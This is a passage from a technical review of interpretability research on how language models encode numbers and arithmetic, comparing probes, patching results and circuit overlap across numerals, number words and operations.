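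An embedding can have a peak at period 10 even if a linear probe can't read a number's last digit from it. Fu and colleagues tested this by training linear probes to classify numbers by their remainder after division by 10. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect classification, a transformer with about 300 million parameters scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, was trained on the same data and had a larger peak, but scored no better than chance. This can happen because the peak depends on differences between average embeddings. The average for numbers ending in 4 can differ from the average for numbers ending in 7 even when the individual embeddings vary so much that the two groups overlap. Fu and colleagues prove that a linear probe needs some power at the relevant periods to beat chance, but that even an arbitrarily large peak doesn't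 guarantee success.

To find out what lets a probe read the last digit, the researchers changed the training data. When they replaced every number with a random one, drawn in proportion to its frequency, the peaks remained but the probe fell to chance. When they swapped numbers between passages, keeping the numbers' order but breaking their link to the surrounding text, the score fell from 85 to 29. When they allowed only one number per passage, the score was 45. The model therefore learns the code both from the words around a number and from other numbers nearby. Architecture and training method also matter. Adding residual connections, which provide the same kind of running total that a transformer has, largely fixed the LSTM's failure.

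Models trained only on addition can learn a similar code in a different way. When numbers of up to nine digits were split into three-digit tokens, each output token was a sum modulo 1,000, apart from any carry, and different training runs converged on periods 2, 5 and 10. When every operand and result fitted into a single token, the arrangement of the numbers varied with the training method and random seed. The periods also depend on the base in which the numbers are written. Training on base-15 addition produced codes for remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15.

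These results weaken one piece of evidence for universality. Štefánik and colleagues ranked the frequencies in each model's number embeddings and found that all the models had the same top 63. But they chose 63 because it was the largest number with perfect agreement, and Fu and colleagues show that similar peaks can come from word counts alone. The probes' accuracy on unseen numbers is stronger evidence, since it requires individual numbers to be distinguishable.

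Fu and colleagues studied only numerals, but their explanation could also apply to number words. "7 days" and "seven days" occur in similar contexts, so training could separately give numerals and number words similar arrangements, without using the same directions for both. The similar structure would then be another case of convergence, this time within one model.

### Rotated codes and joint probes

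Some similarity scores cannot distinguish a shared code from separate codes with the same geometry. Štefánik and colleagues compared models by *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which measures how similar each pair of numbers is within each model, then correlates the two sets of results. This makes sense for different models, whose vectors have no axes in common, but for two formats within one model, it cannot detect a rotation between them. Suppose numerals and number words form the same circle of period 10 in perpendicular planes. The cosine similarity of 3 and 4 is then cos 36°, about 0.81, in both formats. All other pairs match too, so RSA gives a perfect score even though the similarity of "3" and "three" is zero.

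Wu and colleagues' cosine scores would detect this rotation because they directly compare a numeral expression with an English one. Juan and colleagues distinguish identical directions from rotated ones by swapping activations in an experiment on text and images, which a later section covers.

A probe trained on both formats can also succeed when the model stores them separately. In the earlier example of a model that stores numerals at (n, 0) and number words at (0, n), a probe that adds the two coordinates is always right. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) tested probes on Mistral 7B using ordinary numerals such as "570" and scientific notation such as "5.7 × 10²". A probe trained on both notations to predict the logarithm of the value explained more than 99.8% of the variation. A probe trained only on ordinary numerals explained 56% of the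 variation when tested on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation explained 34% when tested on ordinary numerals. Yuchi and colleagues attribute the drop to the narrow training data, so these results don't show whether the model uses one code for both notations.

### Readable numbers that the model may not use

Even a probe that transfers perfectly shows only that the activation contains the number. Yuchi and colleagues asked seven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to pick the larger of two numbers, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Probes identified the larger number from the activations with 93–99% accuracy, while the models' answers were right only 50–70% of the time. Part of this gap arises because the probes were trained on the task, while the models saw a single example. After fine-tuning, the models averaged 92%.

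Patching can test more directly whether a model uses a value that a probe can read. Zhu and colleagues found that a probe could read an operand's value at every later token in the prompt. But when they replaced the activations at a non-digit token with those from a different problem, the answer hardly changed unless the token was the last one in the prompt, so the model was not using the value at the other non-digit tokens.

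Even at the digits, a probe can find more than the model uses. In Mistral 7B, the activation at a digit contains the value of the number up to that point, so at the 6 in "5678" it contains 56. Zhu and colleagues replaced this activation with the one at the same position in "9999", which contains 99. If the model used that value, 5678 + 1234 would become 9978 + 1234, or 11212. The model answered 7212, which is 5978 + 1234, so the patch had changed only the second digit.

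Levy and Geva edited activations along the directions their probes had found. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle at layer 3, which should turn 375 into 325 if the digit is the 7. The model wrote the intended number in 10–15% of cases and came close in about half. Edits along a linear value direction succeeded less than 1% of the time, so the circles affect the answer. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also hold other representations of the number, or may have passed some of the information on before layer 3.

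## Whether numerals and number words use the same neurons and attention heads

Researchers also compare formats by finding the components that matter most for arithmetic in each format, then counting how many the formats share. They find these components by patching or by *ablation*, which removes a component by replacing its output with zero or with an average over many prompts. If the answer gets much worse, the model needed that component.

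### Neurons in GPT-J

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) asked GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" They replaced the output of one MLP or attention block at a time with the same block's output for a question with different numbers. At the last token, attention in the middle layers and the MLPs around layer 20 had large effects on the answer.

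To find out whether those MLPs carry the operands or the result, the paper also used pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that carries the operands should still have a large effect, while one that carries the result should have almost none. With the result fixed, the share of the total MLP effect that came from the later layers at the last token fell from 40.2% to 4.4% for numerals and from 27.8% to 4.5% for number words. In both formats, these MLPs mainly contribute the result.

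Two formats can use the same MLP without using the same parts of it, so Stolfo and colleagues separately patched each of the 4,096 entries of the MLP's output vector in layer 19. They call these entries neurons, but this report has so far used "neuron" for a unit that writes to many entries at once. For each task, they ranked the entries by average effect, using only the numbers from 1 to 20, and then compared the top 400 across tasks.

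Arithmetic questions written in numerals and those written in number words shared 50% of their top 400 neurons. Two random rankings would share 9.8% (400/4,096). Arithmetic and factual questions, such as which country Paris is the capital of, shared about as many as random rankings would. The most useful comparison is with a task in which the model only has to find a number, as in "Paul has 5 apples and 3 pens. How many pens does Paul have?" This task shared 22% with one arithmetic format and 23% with the other.

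The retrieval task helps to rule out similar output vectors for "9" and "nine" as the explanation for the 50% overlap. These vectors may be similar, in which case a model would write to similar entries to produce either word, however it had done the sum. But retrieval questions also have numbers as answers, and they overlapped much less with arithmetic. This comparison is imperfect because the late MLPs matter little for retrieval, so the ranking for that task may be noisier, and noise reduces overlap. Stolfo and colleagues also point out that their measure ignores effect sizes, so an entry that ranks first in one format and 400th in the other counts as shared.

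### Attention heads that count up

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) described attention heads that take one item of an ordered sequence and make the model more likely to output the next. The same head can map "7" to "8", "seven" to "eight" and "Monday" to "Tuesday". The researchers identified these heads from the models' weights. They passed the embedding of a token such as "seven" through the first MLP, then through the matrix that determines what a head writes when it attends to that token, and converted the result into logits. A head passes the test for "seven" if "eight" scores higher than any other number word on their list.

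The full list contains the numerals from 1 to 200, the number words up to "twenty", ordinals such as "first", days and months with their abbreviations, and letters. A *successor head* is one that passes the test for more than half of the tokens. Gould and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

Numerals make up about two thirds of the list, so a head could qualify on numerals alone. Lan, Torr and Barez (2024), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, scored the formats separately in GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads. Head 9.1 (layer 9, head 1) had the correct next item among its top five outputs for 87% of numerals and 91% of number words, compared with about 3% for the average head.

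Head 9.1 doesn't always keep the format of its input. For "six", its top three outputs are "seventh", "eighth" and "seven", and for "August" they are forms of "eighth" and "ninth". This suggests that the head passes on a position in a sequence, and that other parts of the model help determine whether the model's output is a number word, an ordinal or a month.

Gould and colleagues also tested whether the input to a successor head in Pythia-1.4B encodes different formats along the same directions. They trained a linear probe on the numerals from 0 to 500 to predict the remainder after division by 10, then applied it to 102 tokens of other kinds. It was right for 94 of them. The eight errors were two months, three days and three Roman numerals, so it was right for every number word tested, from "one" to "nineteen". This is higher than Levy and Geva's 68.6% for words up to "fifty", but it covers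 only the last digit of numbers with short, common names. The probe's input is also the output of the first MLP for a single token, before the model has combined it with any context.

To learn when Pythia uses its successor head, Gould and colleagues ran the model on 128 passages of ordinary text. At each position, they replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its average, in turn. They then collected the positions where the successor head contributed more to the correct next token than any other head did. About 43% of these involved the next item of a sequence, such as "3" after an earlier "2". In 64 examples of numbered lists, the successor head always contributed the most.

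However, 24% of the cases in ordinary text were acronyms. For instance, the head promotes "GS" after "Generalized Single Step Single Solve (". One head can perform two unrelated functions, so finding it in the circuits for two tasks doesn't show that it does the same thing in both.

### A circuit for continuing sequences

A successor head alone can't continue a sequence, because the model also has to recognise the sequence and find its latest member. Lan and colleagues looked for all the heads and MLPs that GPT-2 Small needs to continue sequences. Their prompts placed numerals, number words or months in otherwise identical text, such as "Kyle born in February. Bob born in March." They measured the logit of the correct next item minus the logit of the last item in the prompt.

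They then removed components one at a time, replacing each one's output with its average over prompts with scrambled sequences, such as "8 1 4" instead of "1 2 3". They left a component out for good if performance stayed above 80% of the full model's, and otherwise put it back. They went through the model repeatedly until they could remove nothing more.

The three circuits that remained shared several important heads. Head 4.4 links neighbouring members of a sequence, head 7.11 appears to move this information to the last token, and head 9.1 attends to the last member and promotes its successor. The MLP in layer 9 seems to be mainly responsible for producing the next member from the last. Before this MLP, the logit lens usually shows the last number in the prompt, and after it, the next number in the sequence.

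Lan and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks. In this table, 100% is the performance of the full model:

| Circuit kept | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |

A circuit for an unrelated task, working out which person a sentence should name next, scored below zero in all three columns. The sequence circuits therefore share something specific to sequences, but they are not interchangeable. The number-word circuit can continue numerals, but the numeral circuit keeps only about half of the model's performance on number words. The number-word circuit contains all but one of the numeral circuit's heads, plus others.

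Even the shared heads are not equally important in both formats. When Lan and colleagues removed head 0.1 from the otherwise intact model, performance fell by 5% on numerals and by 92% on number words. They suggest that GPT-2 may have backup routes for numerals that take over when a head is missing. It is also possible that the extra components for number words read and write the words, and that both formats use the same steps in between. Consistent with this, the logit lens for the sequence "six seven eight nine" shows "10" after the MLP in layer 9, and "ten" only after the last layer.

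The researchers found similar heads in Llama-2-7B and tested whether arithmetic depends on them too. For each type of sequence, they set the outputs of its 80 to 90 heads to zero, out of 1,024 in the model. The model then failed on 98–100% of two-digit additions and 92–96% of two-digit subtractions. When they set 100 random heads to zero instead, it failed on only 33% of the additions and 20% of the subtractions.

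Random heads are a weak control, though, because the pruning had selected heads that the model needs for at least one task, and some of these may matter for many kinds of text. A fairer comparison would remove a similar number of heads that matter for something unrelated to numbers. The results for single-digit addition also cast doubt on whether the damage comes from losing a number code. Removing the heads for months made the model fail on 92% of these sums, compared with 62% for the numeral heads and 46% for the number-word heads.

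There is even less evidence for Spanish. Llama-2 could continue few Spanish sequences, and after "dos tres cuatro cinco" it wrote the numeral "6". Lan and colleagues therefore tested only two prompts with number words. Removing either of two heads that are important for the English and numeral sequences stopped the model from continuing "uno dos tres". For "seis siete ocho", they had to remove a larger set of heads. These two prompts are only suggestive evidence of a shared circuit for digits and Spanish number words, though De Varda and colleagues cite the work as showing one.

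### Overlap in 13 models and four formats

De Varda and colleagues' own study is much larger. They tested 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each problem had two or three operands of two or three digits, and half required a carry. They wrote every problem in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian number words. Median accuracy ranged from 87.4% with numerals to 6.8% with Italian number words.

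Such low scores complicate attribution patching, which requires a measure of the output, usually the logit of the correct answer. If a model nearly always answers incorrectly in Italian, patching with this measure identifies the neurons that would help it answer correctly rather than the ones it relies on. De Varda and colleagues therefore use the model's own answers, right or wrong.

For a problem x, such as "44 + 22 =", they make a second problem x′ by swapping plus and minus, here "44 − 22 =". They record the model's answers, ŷ to the first and ŷ′ to the second. For any run z, its preference for the first answer is

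m(z) = log P(ŷ | z) − log P(ŷ′ | z)

They rescale this preference so that it equals 0 on x′ and 1 on x:

M(z) = (m(z) − m(x′)) / (m(x) − m(x′))

Suppose m is −4 on x′ and 6 on x. If patching one neuron from x into the run on x′ raises m to −3, then M rises from 0 to 0.1, so this neuron accounts for a tenth of the difference. Attribution patching estimates the rise in M for every MLP neuron at the last token of the prompt. De Varda and colleagues average these estimates over all problems in a format and take the top 1% of neurons as the circuit for that format.

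The average Jaccard overlap with a model's numeral circuit was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. To convert these into the share of neurons in common, suppose that each circuit has N neurons and that m of them are in both. The two circuits together then contain 2N − m different neurons, so

J = m / (2N − m), which gives m/N = 2J / (1 + J)

About 25% of the neurons in the English number-word circuit are also in the numeral circuit, compared with about 14% for Spanish and 13% for Italian. These percentages are calculated as 2J/(1+J) from Jaccard indices (J) of 0.145, 0.078 and 0.069, and are approximate because the indices are averages over models. Two random selections of 1% of the neurons would share about 1% of their members, so the overlap is far above chance in every language, but most of the neurons in each number-word circuit are not in the numeral circuit.

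The 25% can't be compared directly with the 50% in GPT-J. Stolfo and colleagues took the top tenth of the output entries in a single layer, while de Varda and colleagues took the top hundredth of the neurons in the whole model. The GPT-J prompts also had the operation in words in both formats, as in "How much is 11 plus 7?", so only the numbers changed. In the 2026 study, "+" also changes to "plus" or "più", and the ranking favors neurons that distinguish adding from subtracting. Part of the difference between formats may therefore come from the operation rather than the numbers.

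The last token, where the researchers measure the neurons, also differs between formats. It is an equals sign in the numeral prompts and "fa" ("makes") in the Italian prompts. Neurons that respond to the end of the prompt could therefore differ between formats even if the neurons that represent the result do not.

### Overlap and correct answers

Across the 13 models, those with more overlap between English number words and numerals were also more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 in Spanish and 0.47 in Italian, and the Italian one was not statistically significant. With so few models, it is hard to tell why overlap and accuracy are correlated. More capable models may have both higher accuracy and more overlap.

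Comparing problems within one model avoids this difficulty. For each number-word problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the neurons in the numeral circuit. This sum, which they call the problem's *loading*, estimates how much the model relies on that circuit. Problems that a model solved tended to have higher loadings than those it got wrong. The correlation between loading and correctness was significant in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian. The median correlations were 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29, respectively. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation in correctness.

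Attribution patching only estimates the effect of a patch, so the researchers repeated the test with real patches. They ran the model on x′, gave the neurons of the numeral circuit the values they had on x, and measured how much of the preference for the first answer returned. In 35 of the 38 combinations of model and format, more of the preference returned on problems the model solved than on problems it got wrong. The relationship was much weaker when they patched random neurons from the same layers.

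Accuracy was close to zero when loading was low and improved when it was high, but the outcome became harder to predict. De Varda and colleagues conclude that a model almost always fails if it doesn't engage the numeral circuit, and can still fail when it does. For example, it may misread a number word or write the answer incorrectly.

Some of this asymmetry follows from the low scores. At the median Italian accuracy of 6.8%, someone who predicted failure every time would be right about 93% of the time without looking at any neurons. Outcomes are much harder to predict for a group of problems with 50% accuracy.

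In Llama 3.1 8B, de Varda and colleagues compared loading with four other predictors. Two were probes trained on 2,000 numeral problems to predict from the model's activations whether its answer would be correct. The others were measures of confidence: the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer, and the *entropy* of its next-token prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. A regression with all five predictors attributed these shares of the variation in correctness to loading and entropy:

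| Format | Loading on the numeral circuit | Next-token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Loading matched or exceeded both probes in all three languages, although it is computed without information about which answers are correct. Entropy was a better predictor than loading, especially in Spanish. Loading still added predictive information when the regression included entropy, so the circuit does more than reflect the model's uncertainty.

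Numeral circuits come from problems that the model mostly solves, which affects how well they predict success with number words. The researchers selected 1,600 problems that Llama solved and 400 that it got wrong in each format, and built a separate numeral circuit from each group. The circuit from solved problems predicted success with number words, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.38. The circuit from failed problems hardly predicted it, but was also based on fewer examples.

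When De Varda and colleagues used these balanced sets for every format, each format's circuit predicted success in all the others, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.53. The circuits for Italian, Spanish and English even predicted success with numerals. In their view, this is what one would expect if all formats draw on a shared arithmetic circuit to different degrees.

The 13% overlap may understate how much the formats have in common when the model succeeds, because the Italian circuit in the main analysis comes mostly from wrong answers. A model that adds incorrectly in Italian may use different neurons because it is failing, and might use many more of the numeral neurons on the problems it gets right. The researchers used the balanced sets to predict correctness but did not measure the overlap again on them.

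### Counting connections instead of neurons

Kisako and colleagues report that models use similar circuits for arithmetic with numerals and with number words, which seems to contradict the low overlap that de Varda and colleagues found. The choice of models can't be the main reason for the difference, since four of the five that Kisako and colleagues tested are also among the 13 in de Varda and colleagues' study.

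One likely reason is that they count connections between attention heads and whole MLPs, not neurons. If numerals and number words use different neurons in the same MLP, the connections to and from that MLP can still be the same. Their prompts are also more alike, because both formats end in "is", as in "The answer to two times one plus three equals is". The two findings are compatible if arithmetic in both formats uses mostly the same connections but partly different neurons within the MLPs.

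Kisako and colleagues also compared different tasks on the same expression. Calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and writing it out as "two times one plus three" used different circuits. The similarity between numeral and number-word calculation therefore isn't just due to the presence of an arithmetic expression.

### How circuits change with the problems

The circuit that researchers find also depends on which problems they choose. When Lan and colleagues changed the prompts, the measures and the way they scrambled the sequences, the circuits varied slightly, but the most important heads usually stayed the same.

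Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this more systematically. They wrote several versions of each of four tasks, including addition, and found a circuit for each version. They then checked whether the model could still do another version of the same task with only that circuit's connections intact. In 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, each version's circuit worked for the other version. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did.

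Addition was more stable than most tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits transferred in both directions for three of the five addition pairs and in one direction for the other two. For example, a circuit found on sums with three operands also worked for sums with two, but the circuit found on two operands did not work for three. This resembles Lan and colleagues' result for numerals and number words, except that here the circuits differed without any change of format. Some of the difference between the circuits for "7 + 2" and "seven plus two" could likewise come from one format being harder for the model.

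The amount of overlap between two circuits was a poor guide to whether one could replace the other. The median Jaccard overlap was 0.54 for pairs in which each circuit could replace the other, 0.55 for pairs in which only one could, and 0.45 for pairs in which neither could. These figures measure overlap in connections, not neurons, but they show that circuits can overlap a great deal without being interchangeable.

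Rai and colleagues also looked for a single circuit for a mix of addition problems and problems about which object is in which box. The circuit for each task alone failed on the other task, but the circuit from the mix worked well on both. About 28% of its connections were in both of the separate circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit and 55% were only in the box circuit. A circuit that works on a whole set of problems may therefore combine several mechanisms. De Varda and colleagues' problems include both addition and subtraction, with two or three operands, so their circuit for each format may also combine several mechanisms.

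Chance is also too low a baseline if unrelated tasks share this many components. Stolfo and colleagues compared arithmetic with factual questions and number retrieval, but de Varda and colleagues include no unrelated task. They also don't report how much two numeral circuits from different samples of problems would overlap. The 25% overlap for English would be large if two such circuits shared only 40% of their neurons, but small if they shared 90%.

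### The same neurons with different values

Even if numerals and number words used exactly the same neurons and attention heads, that would not show that they use the same number code. Suppose that in numeral problems a neuron's activation is 2 when the result is 9 and 4 when the result is 8, and that these activations are swapped in number-word problems. The neuron could rank near the top for both formats and count as shared, but a later layer that decodes 2 as 9 would mistake 8 for 9 in number-word problems.

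De Varda and colleagues' ranking is particularly uninformative about operands. A neuron that responds to 44 in the same way in "44 + 22" and "44 − 22" scores exactly zero, however important it is, because its activation doesn't change between the two runs. Neurons that represent the result can score highly, because the results differ. The overlap therefore reflects the operation and the result much more than the operands.

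The interventions in these studies also stay within one format. When de Varda and colleagues patch the numeral circuit during an Italian problem, they take the new activations from another Italian problem. Kisako and colleagues test whether the numeral circuit works for number words by keeping the same connections, but with activations from number-word prompts. Neither experiment puts an activation from "7" into a calculation with "seven", which would test more directly whether the model can use one in place of the other.

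## Addition, subtraction and multiplication: which parts are reused

A model could represent the 7 in "7 + 2" the same way as the 7 in "7 − 2" and "7 × 2", or it could use a different code for each operation. For every operation, the model has to encode the operands, combine them and write the result, and two operations could share any of these stages without sharing the others.

On the circle of period 10 described earlier, adding 3 rotates the point for 4 forward by 108 degrees, and subtracting 3 rotates it back by the same angle, to the position of 1. Multiplying 4 by 3 triples its angle from 144 to 432 degrees, which is a full turn plus 72 degrees, the position of 2 (the last digit of 12). All three calculations start from the same code for 4, but entirely different neurons could carry them out. The operations could still share neurons at the end, where different problems with the same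 result have to produce the same token.

The activation at "7" is identical in "7 + 2", "7 − 2" and "7 × 2" at every layer, because later tokens can't affect it. The three operations therefore share a representation of the first operand at that position. The open questions are whether they also share a representation of the second operand, which comes after the operator, and whether they still use the same representation once information about the operands reaches the equals sign.

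### Attention heads that fetch the operands

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied problems such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama 3 8B. They used activation patching to find the important attention heads for each operation, then looked for the smallest set of heads that preserved most of the model's performance. This table also counts how many heads each circuit shares with the one for multiplication:

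| Operation | Heads in the circuit | Also in the multiplication circuit | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 4 | 97% |
| Subtraction | 6 | 6 | 98% |
| Division | 6 | 5 | 96% |
| Multiplication | 20 | – | 90% |

Three heads are in all four circuits. At the equals sign, one attends to the first operand, one to the operator and one to the second operand. To find out what these heads copy, the researchers blocked attention so that the token each head reads received no information from earlier tokens. The circuit performed as well as before, so it needs only information about 68 itself from the "68" in "226 − 68", not information about the minus sign. This is good evidence that the operations share their encoding of the second operand too.

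Multiplication seems to use the three common heads and some extra ones. What the extra heads do is unclear, because Nikankin and colleagues analysed the attention of only the common three.

In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) report a similar arrangement in Llama 2 7B. They patched in activations from prompts with no operation, such as "42 nothing 34 is equal to", and found some heads that attend to operands and others that attend to operators. They describe the important heads for addition and subtraction as "almost the same", but they judged this from heat maps and did not measure the overlap. Multiplication and division both involved more heads than addition and subtraction, whereas in Llama 3 division involved no more heads than addition.

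Zhang and colleagues also tested exponentiation, which relied on five heads, including two of the operand heads and two of the operator heads they had found with the basic operations. Removing all five reduced accuracy by more than 60%.

An attention head used for several operations can still matter more for one than for another. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) reports Llama 7B's accuracy on two-digit problems after setting each of its 1,024 heads to zero in turn. The intact model got 74.8% of problems right across the four operations, and 96.8% of additions. Without head 22 in layer 17, accuracy on additions fell to 42.9%. Without head 19 in layer 14, overall accuracy fell to 62.7% but accuracy on additions only fell to 92.5%, so most of the loss must have been in other operations.

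### Neurons that combine the operands

In Llama 3 8B, a probe can read the answer accurately only at the last token, and only from about layer 16 onwards. Nikankin and colleagues therefore searched the MLPs of these later layers for the neurons that produce the answer. They ranked the neurons separately for each operation by patching them one at a time, and found that the top 200 in each layer were enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

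Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One might be active when the first operand is even, and another when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. Each makes the right answer slightly more likely, and the model's output depends on many of them together. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

The average Jaccard overlap between the circuits for two operations was 54%. By the formula in the previous section, this means that about 70% of one circuit's neurons are also in the other. Two random sets of neurons the size of these circuits would share less than 2%. The paper describes the overlap as low and says that about 45% of each operation's important neurons are unique to it, but 45% is roughly the share of the two circuits' combined neurons that belong to only one of them.

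Even so, a neuron that addition and subtraction share may respond to different patterns of operands in each. A neuron always writes the same vector, so if it promotes the numbers from 150 to 180, it does so whenever it is active. To help with both "226 − 68" and "90 + 68", which equal 158, it has to be active for different pairs of operands depending on the operator. The two operations would then use the same neuron to write the result but combine the operands by different rules. Other neurons are useful for only one operation. For example, a neuron that promotes "0" when the operands are equal helps with "68 − 68" but has to stay inactive for "68 + 68".

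### Circuits for single digits

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found much less overlap between addition and subtraction. They looked for neurons that each handle one digit position, using three-digit problems without carrying or borrowing. In "347 + 231", for example, the units digits are 7 and 1. A neuron belongs to the units circuit if its activation varies a lot between problems with different pairs of units digits, but little between problems with the same pair.

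They tested these circuits by swapping activations between problems. The base 347 + 231 equals 578, and the donor 261 + 512 equals 773. If the units circuit controls only the last digit, giving its neurons the donor's values should change the answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, the swap produced exactly the intended change this often when the two problems differed in their second operand:

| Digit changed | Addition | Subtraction |
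|---|---|---|
| Units | 51% | 49% |
| Tens | 33% | 19.5% |
| Hundreds | 68.5% | 51% |

Addition and subtraction therefore both have circuits of this kind, but they use mostly different neurons. Of the 100 highest-scoring neurons in each layer, the two operations shared an average of 19% for units, 9.2% for tens and 19.8% for hundreds.

These figures may understate the real overlap. In layer 15, the tens circuits share two of their top 50 neurons and still only two of their top 1,000. Two random lists of 1,000 neurons from a layer of about 14,000 would share around 70, so at least one of the lists probably contains far fewer than 1,000 neurons. The two studies also rank neurons differently. Nikankin and colleagues rank them by their effect on the answer, while Baeumel and colleagues rank them by how well they distinguish pairs of digits, whether or not the model uses that distinction.

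The swaps don't test whether the operations share a number code either, because the base and donor problems always used the same operation, addition or subtraction. A stronger test would put a units digit from a subtraction into an addition.

### Where subtraction differs from addition

Both neuron studies used only subtractions whose results are not negative. Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* that models behave very differently when the result is negative. They tested eight pretrained models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Qwen3-8B got almost 100% of additions right but only about 57% of subtractions, and OLMo-2-32B got over 99% of additions and about 56% of subtractions right.

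Half of the subtractions had a negative result, so a model that never wrote a minus sign could score at most 50%. This accounts for most of the gap. Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-70B scored almost perfectly when the result was positive, but below 5% when it was negative. The same happened when the researchers wrote a − b as −b + a, so the problem is with negative results rather than a minus sign between two numbers.

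To find out whether the models had at least calculated the size of the result, Jobanputra and colleagues scored the answers again without regard to the sign. They also repeated the test with five solved examples in the prompt. These are the results for four of the models on problems with negative answers:

| Model | No examples: correct | No examples: ignoring sign | Five examples: correct | Five examples: ignoring sign |
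|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 3.7% | 95.6% | 19.0% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.2% | 49.1% | 1.5% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4% | 36.9% | 4.9% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.4% | 72.4% | 55.1% | 90.7% |

When the answer to a subtraction is negative, almost all of OLMo-2-13B's errors come from leaving out the minus sign, as in answering "4" to "3 − 7". But without examples in the prompt, five of the eight models got the size of the answer right, ignoring the sign, in only 25–49% of cases. With five examples, every model got the size right at least 87% of the time, but six of them still gave the correct signed answer less than 20% of the time. A model that leaves out only the sign has combined the operands almost correctly, and its mistake may arise only when it writes the result.

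Jobanputra and colleagues also trained linear probes on the last layer of three models to predict whether the result was negative. The probes were more than 99% accurate. They conclude that the models represent the sign but often fail to write it. However, the sign depends only on which operand is larger, so a probe could succeed by comparing the operands even if the model never represents a negative result. For two of the three models, the operands ranged only from 0 to 9, which allows just 90 problems with unequal operands. The researchers did not use interventions to test whether the models use the information the probes found.

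Instruction-tuned versions of the same models got 88–100% of the negative results right. They could also write up to 500 tokens, compared with 20 for the pretrained models, so some of the improvement may come from working through the problem in text.

### Multiplication and overlapping probes

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison of addition and multiplication. They listed 108 quantities that a model might represent at the equals sign, including operands, digits, carries and partial products. For each quantity, they grouped the activations by its value and looked for directions along which the group averages differed more than they would by chance. They did this at five layers in each of three models (GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B) and found such directions in 89% of the 1,620 combinations of quantity, layer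 and model.

They then measured the angles between the subspaces for different quantities. On average, 80% of pairs of subspaces in addition and 90% in multiplication were closer than expected by chance. Quantities that depend on the same digits can produce this overlap without a common number code, so the overlap does not by itself show that the models use one.

Suppose a model stores only the two units digits of an addition, x and y, along perpendicular directions. If all digits are equally common, x and y both average s/2 across the problems with x + y = s. The average activation for those problems is (s/2, s/2), which moves along the diagonal as s increases. The method therefore finds a direction for the sum that is 45 degrees from the direction for x. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so 45 degrees is much closer than chance, and the sum and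 x count as overlapping even though the model never calculates the sum.

In multiplication, one subspace can lie entirely inside another. In 23 × 17 = 391, the units digits multiply to 21, which determines both the carry, 2, and the last digit of the answer, 1. The only products of two digits that end in 1 are 1, 21 and 81, so the average activation for answers ending in 1 is a weighted average of the average activations for these three products. The same holds for the other last digits. Apart from noise, any direction that separates answers by their last digit must therefore lie in the subspace for the product of the units digits, however the model encodes numbers.

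The two rates also describe overlap within each operation, so they don't show whether a model represents 23 with the same directions in "23 + 17" as in "23 × 17".

Kumar and colleagues tried to separate related quantities. They fitted curves such as helices to the activations, removed the directions of related quantities, and checked whether the evidence for each curve grew stronger. It did in only 19% of 1,330 cases. In the other 81%, they concluded that the quantity's curve came from a related quantity. Carries and the digits of the answer never had a curve of their own.

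They also tested whether the models use these subspaces, by replacing the activation's coordinates in a subspace with their average. This table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 21.5 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 15.5 | 20.0 |

The subspaces therefore also matter for multiplication. But because they overlap so much, an edit aimed at the carry may also remove information about the operands' digits, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show which quantity the model needed. The multiplication results also come from a narrower set of problems. All 10,000 additions of numbers from 0 to 99 had answers that fit in one token, but only 3,023 multiplications did.

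There is much less causal evidence for a shared number code in multiplication than in addition and subtraction. Researchers have tested subspaces learned on addition in subtraction problems, but none of the studies above inserts a number's representation from a multiplication problem into an addition problem and checks whether the model calculates with it. The studies show that multiplication uses some of the same heads to fetch its operands, and probably many of the same neurons, but not that these neurons represent a number in the same way for both operations.

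## Moving activations between formats and languages

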